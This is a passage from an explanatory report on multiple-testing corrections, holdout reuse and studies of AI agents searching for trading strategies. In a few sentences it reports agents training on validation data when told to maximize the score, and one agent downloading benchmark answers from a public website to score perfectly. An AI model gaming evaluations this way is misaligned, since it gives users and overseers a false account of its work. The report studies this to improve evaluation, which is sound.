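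Real differences in quality also widen the spread, and the formula counts them as luck. A single faulty backtest can raise the threshold much more. If a leaky strategy with a ratio of 35 were among the 100 trials, the threshold would jump from 1.13 to about 9, and no strategy without a leak could pass. *What survives honest evaluation?* leaves its deliberately leaky strategy out of the calculation for this reason, but an agent can't exclude a leaky strategy it hasn't detected.

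*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that a strategy can pass every test that corrects for multiple trials and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program.

### The cost in missed discoveries

A stricter test that rejects more lucky strategies also rejects more good ones. The t-statistic is about the yearly Sharpe ratio times √years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6, somewhat better than the US stock market's, needs (2/0.6)² = 11.1 years of data before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. At that point it still has only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 0.6 as above. For an 80% chance it needs about 22 years.

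| Years of data | Chance that a true ratio of 0.6 passes as a single trial (t above 2) | Chance that it passes Bonferroni's test for 100 trials (t above 3.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 2% |
| 10 | 46% | 6% |
| 20 | 75% | 21% |
| 50 | 99% | 78% |

With five years of data, the correction for 100 trials rejects this strategy 98% of the time. So if an agent reports that nothing passed, the user has learned very little about whether any of the strategies were good.

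The less strict methods help only somewhat. Harvey and Liu calculate the return a strategy must earn to be significant after 300 tests. With 20 years of monthly data and a standard deviation of 10% a year, the hurdle is 4.4% a year for a single test, 7.4% if they control the false discovery rate and 8.4% if they use Bonferroni. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6, which means 6% a year at that level of risk, would clear the 7.4% hurdle about one time in four.

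When the sample is short, the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold can be too high for any realistic strategy to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies on 139 days of data after a project with 545 recorded trials. The threshold for one strategy was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, far above any ratio in the study. Many of the 545 trials measured things like prediction error and had no Sharpe ratio, so the paper used a theoretical formula for the spread of ratios across trials. The trial count was honest, but 139 days of data could not have confirmed a realistic strategy after that many trials.

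The choice of correction therefore depends on what each error costs. A user who rejects a good strategy loses what it would have earned, while one who accepts a worthless strategy pays trading fees and takes on risk for nothing in return. A user could respond to a doubtful result by investing a small amount and collecting more data, but a pass-or-fail test doesn't allow for that option.

### Disclosure as a correction

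An investor who sees only a strategy's score can't apply any of these methods. Bailey and colleagues write that published backtests almost never state the number of trials. One added line would give readers the other figures they need to calculate the deflated ratio: the number of trials, the spread of the trials' scores, the number of returns, and the returns' skewness and kurtosis.

US rules require something weaker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how investment advisers advertise "hypothetical performance", meaning results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved. This includes backtests and targeted returns, according to *The SEC's New Marketing Rule, Practically Speaking*, by the law firm Troutman. Advisers who advertise hypothetical performance must have policies to ensure that it is relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. They must also give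 the audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figures, and their risks and limitations.

*Investment Adviser Marketing* (Federal Register, 2021), the SEC's explanation of the rule, comes close to requiring advisers to disclose the number of trials. The limitations it lists for disclosure, where applicable, include that the adviser "generated dozens of other, varying performance results applying different assumptions". But it doesn't require advisers to say how many results there were or what they showed. They can describe their method in general terms, without the details a reader would need to replicate the figures. An investor could therefore learn that other backtests existed without being able to tell whether there were 24 or 2,400.

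More recent guidance on the Sharpe ratio, in the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), concerns fees. According to these staff answers, last updated in January, staff would not recommend action against an adviser who shows the ratio before fees, provided the advertisement labels it as such and shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently. A fee of 1% a year lowers the ratio by 0.17 for a strategy with a standard deviation of 6%, while luck raised it by 1.13 in the example of 100 trials. However, most of the SEC's enforcement actions under its marketing rule have involved hypothetical performance, according to the Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*.

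Brokers come under separate rules from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which largely banned performance projections until the SEC approved an exception on 15 October 2026. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* that brokers may now communicate projected or targeted returns for a security, portfolio or strategy. The original proposal would have explicitly required them to state whether a projection was net of fees, explain why actual results might differ, and have a reasonable, documented basis for their assumptions. The final text dropped these three requirements, but brokers must still explain the criteria, assumptions and risks, and keep records of where a projection came from. The SEC argues that FINRA's general standards already require brokers to be able to support their figures. FINRA expects the change to affect mainly institutions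 and other sophisticated investors, and said projections would usually not suit a general retail audience.

A user who asks their own agent for a backtest may get none of these disclosures. In its 2021 explanation, the SEC exempts interactive financial analysis tools that advisers offer investors from the conditions on hypothetical performance, but this explanation predates AI agents that can run hundreds of backtests on request. The user can still ask the agent how many trials it ran and how each scored, which is more than an adviser must disclose in an advertisement.

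## Does holding data back still work when an agent keeps testing against it?

Finance's corrections adjust a strategy's score after a search. A holdout, which is data kept out of that search, should give an unbiased score without adjustment. But if the agent sees the holdout score, changes the strategy and tests again, the holdout has influenced the new version and is no longer out-of-sample.

In the earlier example, the agent searches four years of prices and the fifth is held out. With a standard error of about 1.0, a worthless strategy has a 7% chance of scoring above 1.5 in that fifth year. If the agent submits ten worthless strategies and luck affects each one independently, the chance that at least one scores above 1.5 is about 50%.

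This is ordinary multiple testing, and a user who counted the holdout tests could correct for it. The problem gets worse when the agent builds on the results. Suppose it tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on the holdout year, keeps the 50 or so that made money, and divides the investment equally among them. The best strategy has an expected holdout ratio of 2.5, but the combined portfolio will score about 5.6. The 50 strategies average a ratio of about 0.8 by luck, and spreading the money over them divides the risk by √50. The portfolio's true ratio is still zero. A user who corrected for 101 tests would expect the best ratio from luck alone to be about 2.5, and so would accept the portfolio.

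The best score among *k* worthless strategies grows roughly with √(2 ln k), while the combined score grows with √k. Testing 400 strategies instead of 100 would raise the best score only to 3.0 and the combined score to 11.3. Real strategies tend to get lucky or unlucky together, so an agent would gain less than this from combining them.

Statisticians call an analysis adaptive when earlier results determine what the analyst tests next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that such an analysis can overfit the holdout. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. They split the examples evenly between a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label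 had the same sign and was reasonably large in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier was right over 63% of the time on both sets.

Checking every attribute against the holdout caused the error here, even though it looks like good practice. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the holdout, would not have helped, because it would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

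### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program, which they call Thresholdout, between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but reaches the holdout only through these steps:

1. The analyst submits a model whose score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples it classifies correctly.
2. The program calculates the score on the training data and on the holdout.
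3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's record. The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answers, so the analyst can't fit a model to the quirks of particular examples. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the overfitting and gave estimates accurate to within about four percentage points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

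The number of models the analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that can overfit grows only about as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this second limit in proposing an alternative. The limit suits an analyst who seldom overfits, but a trading agent submits strategies because they did well on the training data. In the earlier example, the best of 100 candidates scored 1.24 but had a true ratio of 0.2. For nearly every submission, the gap between the training and holdout scores would exceed a sensible threshold and use up some of the budget.

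The formal guarantee also needs a lot of data. With the theorem's constants, checking 100 models to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfitted models, takes about 55 million holdout examples, while a year has about 252 trading days. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and caution that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

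### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face this problem openly. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, participants submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard and submit again. Kaggle ranks the final entries on separate data, but the public scores can still mislead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a participant has clearly improved:

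1. Record the participant's best error rate so far, and choose a step size, such as 0.01.
2. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the holdout.
3. If it is lower than the best by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step, release it and record it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, return the old best again.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and the best error rate so far is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.195 gets the answer 0.20, and so does one with 0.30, but one with 0.183 gets 0.18. Because the participant can't tell small improvements from failures, collecting slightly lucky submissions and combining them no longer works. The error rate can't fall below zero, so a step of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many times the participant submits.

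Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of holdout examples, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √(k/n). They attacked both kinds of leaderboard by submitting random yes-or-no answers to 4,000 questions and combining the better submissions by majority vote. By the same reasoning as in the portfolio example, 500 random submissions should be enough to score about 58% on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission.

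A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It requires a new submission to beat the best one so far by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They describe this as a heuristic, since it amounts to a lenient significance test (at roughly the 15% level) with no correction for repeated testing. It would be coarse on a one-year trading holdout. If the luck in two versions of a strategy has a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their ratios has a standard error of √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. The agent would learn nothing about any refinement that added less than that.

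The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition to predict photo quality. But little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder doesn't harm ordinary participants.

The guarantee also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when a user gives four agents separate access to the same holdout and lets them share results.

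### Counting what the agent could have learned

The Ladder works by limiting how much information about the holdout can reach the participant. The description-length bound expresses this as a formula. If someone fixes a single model before seeing the holdout, and its score averages *n* independent numbers between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

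Now suppose an adaptive search could have ended in any of *M* models, depending on the answers it received. If the list of *M* is fixed in advance, the chance that any model on it is off by more than ε is at most *M* times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of error, and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The formula holds however adaptive the searcher is, because it already covers every model the searcher might have reached. The only other requirement is a way to keep *M* small.

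Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the bound to AI agents that develop machine-learning models. In their version of the Ladder the agent receives one bit per submission, which indicates whether the model beat the previous best. They allow at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divide a 5% chance of error equally among the seven. The agent's first submission always counts as an improvement, so *M* is 1 at that point. With 5,000 validation examples (the data the agent tests against), the bound is

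√( ln(2 × 7/0.05) / 10,000 ) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have occurred at any of the remaining 49 submissions. That makes about 14 million possible histories, but the logarithm of 14 million is only 16.5, so the bound rises just to 4.7 points.

If the agent had received exact scores instead, each answer could have taken any of 5,001 values. After 49 such answers, the bound would exceed 20 points, too wide to be useful. The agent might overfit by less than that, but counting histories could no longer rule out overfitting by 20 points.

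### Do research agents overfit in practice?

Bertran and colleagues review earlier studies in which reusing the same machine-learning benchmarks for years mostly did not cause the serious overfitting that theory suggests is possible. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and co-authors built new test sets for two heavily used collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped noticeably, but models that had improved on the old tests had mostly improved on the new ones too. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and co-authors compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. A 2025 study of automated tuning, however, found that overfitting to validation data was common. It was usually mild, but sometimes left a model worse than its default settings would have.

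Several explanations could be right at once. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a holdout only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Another is that competing models make similar predictions, which lowers the effective number of trials. Bertran and colleagues test a third, that successful strategies can be described in a few words and so can contain little information about the validation data.

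This can be tested with agents because, unlike human researchers, they can start again with no memory. One agent searched for a good model while receiving validation scores. A second compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). A third had to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data, without the validation data. All three used Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight datasets covered census records, gene expression, sentiment, image classification (two sets), image generation, language modelling and human preferences between answers.

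The rebuilt model matched or came within 5% of the original at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new best. Prompts of 64 tokens did no better. The three failures were all in image classification. One language-modelling strategy, with about 30 non-default choices, could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to eight.

The 5% margin is generous, however. On the census data, agents with a blank prompt reached 79.2% accuracy and the best models reached about 82%, so an agent told nothing would have passed. The same is true of the sentiment data, where the figures were 91.1% and about 94%. The gene-expression data are a better test, because agents with a blank prompt reached only 62% and the best models reached about 75%.

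The formal bound adds little here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the bound for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, though most are gibberish.

Their one-bit experiment provides a firmer guarantee. On all eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each model had set a new best did as well as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. So the agents didn't need the exact scores, which also make attacks like the majority vote possible. For the five classification datasets, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

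Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. The agents had trained their models on the validation data, much as coding agents sometimes pass the tests without doing what the user asked. When fresh agents tried to reproduce the results at all 102 checkpoints from 128-token prompts, they failed at all 38 of the overfitted ones and at six of the other 64.

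The instruction alone may not have caused this. Some tasks also had deliberate labelling errors or much smaller validation sets, with 200 images instead of 5,000 in one case. The experiment changed these conditions at the same time as the instruction and the agent's access to examples, so we can't separate their effects. Access must have mattered, though, because an agent can't train on examples it doesn't have.

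### When the scoring itself is inconsistent

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that enter past Kaggle competitions, seemed to show agents overfitting badly. Better search methods raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on the easier part of the benchmark. Choosing each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, about as much as the better search methods did.

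Some of that gap would appear even without overfitting, because the highest of many test scores is itself inflated by selection bias, and no honest method could match it.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked for the cause. In earlier systems, each agent wrote its own scoring code and often made its own split of the data. The new system instead uses Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It splits the labelled data once, before the search begins, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program does the scoring. The agents see the search scores but not the correct answers, and they see nothing from the last 10%.

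Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, with three runs of 72 hours each, and measured percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent would have beaten. Without the hidden evaluation, the agents' average rank did not improve between 24 hours (56.8) and 72 hours (56.3). With it, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. The researchers report that the hidden evaluation added 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although these averages imply 15.0 and 19.7.

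Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final entry was chosen by search score. They should have worsened if the agents had been memorizing the search data. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made very little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, not memorization. They add that agents with more computing power might still overfit in future.

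This noise also causes selection bias. When each candidate has its own split, some get easy validation examples, and an agent that keeps the highest score favours them. With a single fixed split, unusually easy examples raise every candidate's score and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Bugs do more damage. In one case, an agent's scoring code compared text labels with numbers and returned a perfect score whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would have kept that model as its best forever.

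A trading agent that runs every backtest on the same five years already has much of this consistency, but loses it if it can choose a different start date, set of companies or trading cost for each candidate strategy. In trading, a fixed test still removes only part of the luck, because one strategy can be lucky and an unrelated one unlucky over the same five years.

Hiding the answers also fails if the agent can find them elsewhere. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11. A manual audit raised concerns about five of those. On one of the five, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from a public website and scored perfectly. Past share prices are just as easy to download, so a user who holds back last year's prices also has to control the agent's internet access.

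### Why trading data allow less reuse

Much of the difference comes from sample size. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, validation sets for classification had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while a trading year has about 252 daily returns. The description-length bound applies to the share of days on which a strategy correctly predicts whether prices will rise or fall, if the days are independent. It doesn't apply directly to a Sharpe ratio, which isn't an average of numbers between 0 and 1. The table uses the same limits as before, 50 submissions and seven improvements.

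| Observations in the holdout | Bound at the first improvement | Bound at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 252 (one year of trading days) | 10.6 points | 20.9 points |
| 1,260 (five years) | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 5,000 (a small benchmark, or 20 years of trading days) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 (a large benchmark) | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If every day's gain or loss were the same size, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would be right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With one-bit feedback and 20 years of daily prices in the holdout, the bound is only just tight enough to distinguish this excellent strategy from a worthless one after seven improvements. With one year of prices, it is too loose to do so even for the first strategy the agent submits.

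The bound is a worst case, but ordinary standard errors show a similar contrast. On the gene-expression data, agents improved accuracy from about 57% to 75%, a gain of around 50 standard errors with 20,000 examples. Raising a strategy's true Sharpe ratio from zero to 1.5 moves its expected score on a one-year holdout by only 1.5 standard errors. An agent working on gene expression can therefore learn a lot from being told "better" or "not better", while for a trading agent that answer would mostly reflect luck.

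Switching from monthly to daily prices helped the trader little, and switching to hourly prices would also help little. But machine learning's advantage shrinks when models perform almost equally well. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in the photo competition and, after correcting for multiple testing, found that only two differed significantly from the leader.

New data must also resemble the old. Bertran and colleagues mostly split a single pool of examples at random to create their validation and holdout sets, so the two differed only by chance. Their bound assumes that every observation comes independently from one unchanging distribution. But a trading holdout comes from one period, and the user invests in another. A strategy could pass an unused holdout and still stop working because the market changed. Many published predictors probably weakened for this reason.

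A short description also offers less protection in trading. A rule that compares a 13-day average price with an 87-day average fits into 32 tokens. If that pair was the luckiest of 200 tried, another agent could read the prompt, rebuild the rule exactly and get the same score on the same prices. The compression test catches agents that copy large amounts of validation data into a model, but it would miss a simple rule that happened to suit a short price history.

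The bound also assumes that information about the holdout reaches the final model only through the measured channel. Bertran and colleagues guard against the possibility that a language model may already have seen the validation data during its training, which would break this assumption. But a model trained on recent text almost certainly knows which companies did well in the last few years. The instruction "buy Nvidia", for example, is only a few tokens long and describes a strategy with a superb record up to 2025.

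Limiting the agent to one-bit answers and a fixed number of tests would reduce the damage from reusing the holdout data, and doing so had no drawback in the machine-learning experiments. But a year of prices contains too little information to guide a long search, so some trading researchers test on a holdout only once, after the search has ended.

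## What happens when AI agents search for trading strategies?

In 2026, several researchers let AI agents search for trading strategies using older prices. Most of the strategies failed when the researchers tested them on prices the agents had not used.

For *What survives honest evaluation?*, Eray Gençay asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to propose 100 strategies for trading large US companies. The agent assembled each strategy from an approved list of components rather than writing code. The components included past returns, trading volume and rules for turning a signal into purchases, and a program rejected anything that wasn't on the list. The agent could correct a rejected choice and continue, and 99 of its 100 proposals were valid. When a model worked without these step-by-step checks, none of its 60 proposals were usable.

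The data covered 453 companies, and on any date a strategy could trade only the 200 most heavily traded in recent months. The agent saw results for 2017 to 2021 but never for 2022 to 2025. Each valid proposal went through the same backtest, which deducted trading costs and recorded the trial in the ledger, so the agent couldn't run an unrecorded trial. The ledger reached 102 trials, including a few comparison strategies.

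The best strategy bet against recent price moves, took account of unusual trading volume, and reselected its shares each month. Its in-sample Sharpe ratio was 1.69, which met the user's target of 1.5 and was well above the 1.15 from holding all the shares. The threshold for luck after 102 trials was 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 86%, short of the required 95%. In the four unseen years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% from holding all the shares.

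The search results already contained a hint of this. A threshold of 1.21 after 102 trials implies that the trials' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Luck alone would produce about 0.45 over five years, so the candidates seem to have differed very little in quality. If their average true ratio was zero, the shrinkage formula puts the winner's true ratio at about 0.2. This estimate is rough because the same chance events affected many of the candidates. Its closeness to 0.18 is partly a coincidence, since a ratio measured over four years has a standard error of 0.5.

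The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, even though the winner's advantage had disappeared. Most of the candidates lost money, so the winner still ranked above them.

### Other searches, and the funds that passed

Gençay repeated the search with a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and with five shorter runs of GPT-4.1. Another search used 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds, gold and other assets, and reserved nine years of data for out-of-sample testing instead of four.

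| Strategy | In-sample Sharpe ratio | Out-of-sample Sharpe ratio | Out-of-sample return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US shares, 2022–2025 out of sample** | | | |
| GPT-4.1's best of 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best of 100 proposals | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Five shorter GPT-4.1 searches | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 26% to 33% |
| All the shares, held equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 41% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 52% |
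| **39 funds, 2017–2025 out of sample** | | | |
| The agent's best strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Randomly weighted portfolio | −0.57 | 0.55 | 23% |
| All 39 funds, held equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | 108% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 249% |

Claude Sonnet 5 tried more combinations of components than GPT-4.1 (39 against 22), but its best score was much lower. The best of its 80 valid proposals scored only 0.44, while the best of 80 independent worthless strategies would be expected to score about 1.1. Many of its proposals were probably worse than worthless, which can happen when a strategy incurs trading costs for no benefit.

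The five shorter runs are the most favourable result for the agents. All five winners were strategies that trade on sudden increases in volatility, and all five made money out of sample. None passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test, with results between 15% and 29% after 18 trials each. The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five winners were nearly identical and so shared their luck. The winners' out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were also about the same as those from simply holding the shares. But over four years even the S&P 500 fund's ratio was only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so a strategy of similar quality would have had little chance of passing the test.

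Over nine years, the S&P 500 fund and the equal holding of all 39 funds did pass, meaning that the 95% interval for each one's out-of-sample ratio excluded zero. The test therefore doesn't reject everything, which would make it useless. Both benefited, however, from a long rise in share prices during the period. Even the randomly weighted portfolio almost passed, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.18. A user who saw only its 23% profit on unseen data might have attributed it to skill.

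Gençay also tested a personal system for trading gold, and treated it as a single strategy fixed in advance, so the test made almost no adjustment for multiple testing. The system gained 34% in the first ten years and lost 13% in the next nine, while gold returned 257%. Counting it as one trial leaves out any versions that Gençay tried while developing it.

### A strategy that used tomorrow's returns

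The leaky strategy mentioned earlier used each share's next-day return. Gençay built it by hand to test the statistical checks. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 out of sample, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 100%.

The deflated ratio tests only for luck, so it doesn't catch this strategy. On five years of data, one would have to try more than 10^1,300 independent worthless strategies to expect a best score of 35. A holdout doesn't catch it either, because the strategy uses the next day's returns there too. The agent couldn't build this strategy because no component on the approved list contains future data.

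A ratio of 35 would alert anyone, but more ordinary leaks produce believable profits. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after a headline reports good results and bets against it after bad ones. When headlines were matched to prices by date and trades were made at closing prices, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When the rule could use each headline only after publication and trades were made at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. A headline published at 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the first version could trade on news before it was published.

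A search can also select a strategy that uses information unavailable at the time of the trade. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a search over 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. The only one that passed used trading volume from the period whose outcome it was predicting.

### A holdout that opens once

Zhang's system is built to limit how often a search can use its data. A language model proposes hypotheses in a fixed format, and a separate program tests them on three successive periods, called discovery, validation and holdout. The program rejects near-copies of earlier ideas and lets at most three candidates through to validation. Before it opens the holdout, it permanently records that the holdout has been used, so nobody can rerun the test, even if it crashes.

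The most revealing case was the model's thirteenth run, which produced a rule for trading options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. The rule was to sell insurance on Mondays and Tuesdays against a fall in the fund that day, if the price was high enough, with a cap on the possible loss.

| Period | Length | Trades | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About 18 months | 221 | 2.94 |
| Validation | 6 months | 43 | 3.34 |
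| Holdout | 6 months | 72 | 0.26 |

A user with a target of 1.5 would have accepted the rule after either of the first two tests. In the holdout, the rule's profit per trade fell by about 90%. It still made money overall and passed eight of nine checks, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it.

The holdout doesn't prove that the rule was worthless. An annualized ratio measured over six months has a standard error of at least 1.4, so the scores of 3.34 and 0.26 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. But a true ratio near 3 now looks unlikely, and a user who had invested expecting one would probably have been badly disappointed.

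Zhang lists about two dozen research campaigns, most of which found nothing. Some strategies that passed early on exposed gaps in the checks. Four of 232 simple rules for trading funds passed the discovery stage. All four used the same signal, but some bought after prices had risen for 20 days and others bought after they had fallen. The signal was irrelevant, because almost any rule that bought these funds would have made money in a rising market. An overnight options strategy passed every validation check before Zhang found that 56% of its payoff came from the market's rise. Tests of that kind of strategy now remove the market's effect.

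Two results survived. The first was that shares that traded unusually heavily away from public exchanges later had lower returns. The pattern held in every year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8, which are hard to explain by luck even after many trials. The second came from a test of whether a sudden move in one company's share price tends to continue. The data did not support this, but the worst-hit shares on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover afterwards. This finding is weaker because Zhang had not written it down as a hypothesis before the test. Zhang describes both as research findings rather than strategies ready to trade, and doesn't say whether the language model proposed either.

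Gençay and Zhang each designed a system, ran it and wrote the report alone, so neither set of results has had an outside check. Both had an incentive to show that their system rejects bad strategies, but they also published the failures, which makes their results less vulnerable to selection bias than those of a paper that reports only one successful strategy.

### Published trading agents over longer periods

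Many published agents read prices and news each day and decide what to buy, rather than searching for a fixed rule. Their track records are usually short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* lists one agent that its creators tested for three months on three companies, and two others, FinMem and FinAgent, tested for six months on five or six companies. The researchers built FINSABER, a testing system that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later disappeared from the market, and used it to retest FinMem and FinAgent.

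FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares over six months. The new test first covered the same six months and gave 0.93 with one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.40 with another. Some of the gap may come from trading costs and the risk-free rate, which the earlier studies did not fully specify.

FINSABER then repeatedly picked companies from historical lists of the S&P 500 and let each agent trade them. When it picked five at random, buying and holding the shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Buying and holding also beat both agents on companies chosen for strong recent returns or for low volatility. Neither agent had statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. FinAgent's alpha on companies with strong recent returns was high, at 6.6% a year, but its p-value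 was 0.35, so luck could easily account for it.

More recent models have not done clearly better. Wang's benchmark tested six of them over 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs. No run had significant alpha after adjusting for the market and three common investment styles. An agent would have needed alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance, so this is weak evidence about any single run. The average alpha across all runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

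Wang also replaced each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Removing the news headlines or swapping them between companies made no measurable difference to returns.

Luck also comes from randomness in the model's own answers. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, had returns that differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

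Readers may find it hard to adjust for such problems themselves. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (2026) audits thirty studies of language models in trading. According to Gençay's summary, it finds that they describe their agents' design more consistently than they describe the assumptions behind their tests.

### When the model remembers the test period

A language model is trained on text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff, so it may have learned which companies did well during the backtest. This is a form of leakage that earlier trading programs didn't have, and correcting the dates in a data file doesn't remove it.

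Wang measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving the model any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after the training cutoff, it fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

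*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents profit from such memories. Agents decided whether to trade before companies announced their earnings, once with the company's name and the dates shown and once with both hidden. For announcements before its training cutoff, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per announcement when it saw the names and dates, and 0.01% when it didn't. For announcements after the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per announcement when it saw them.

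This comparison is strong evidence of memory because both versions covered the same announcements, so a lucky period can't explain the gap. But with three other models, hiding the names changed the result by no more than 0.07% per announcement. One of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, had clearly memorized something. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, it correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after. The drop could be chance, as there were only 137 later announcements, but 59.2% is about four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

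Other studies have found that agents do worse once a test moves past the training cutoff. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes *Profit Mirage*, a paper in which the best agents lost at least half their performance and many lost almost all of it. Selection bias could also cause a fall like this, because researchers often develop an agent on data from before the cutoff. Hiding names within the same period helps to separate selection bias from memorization.

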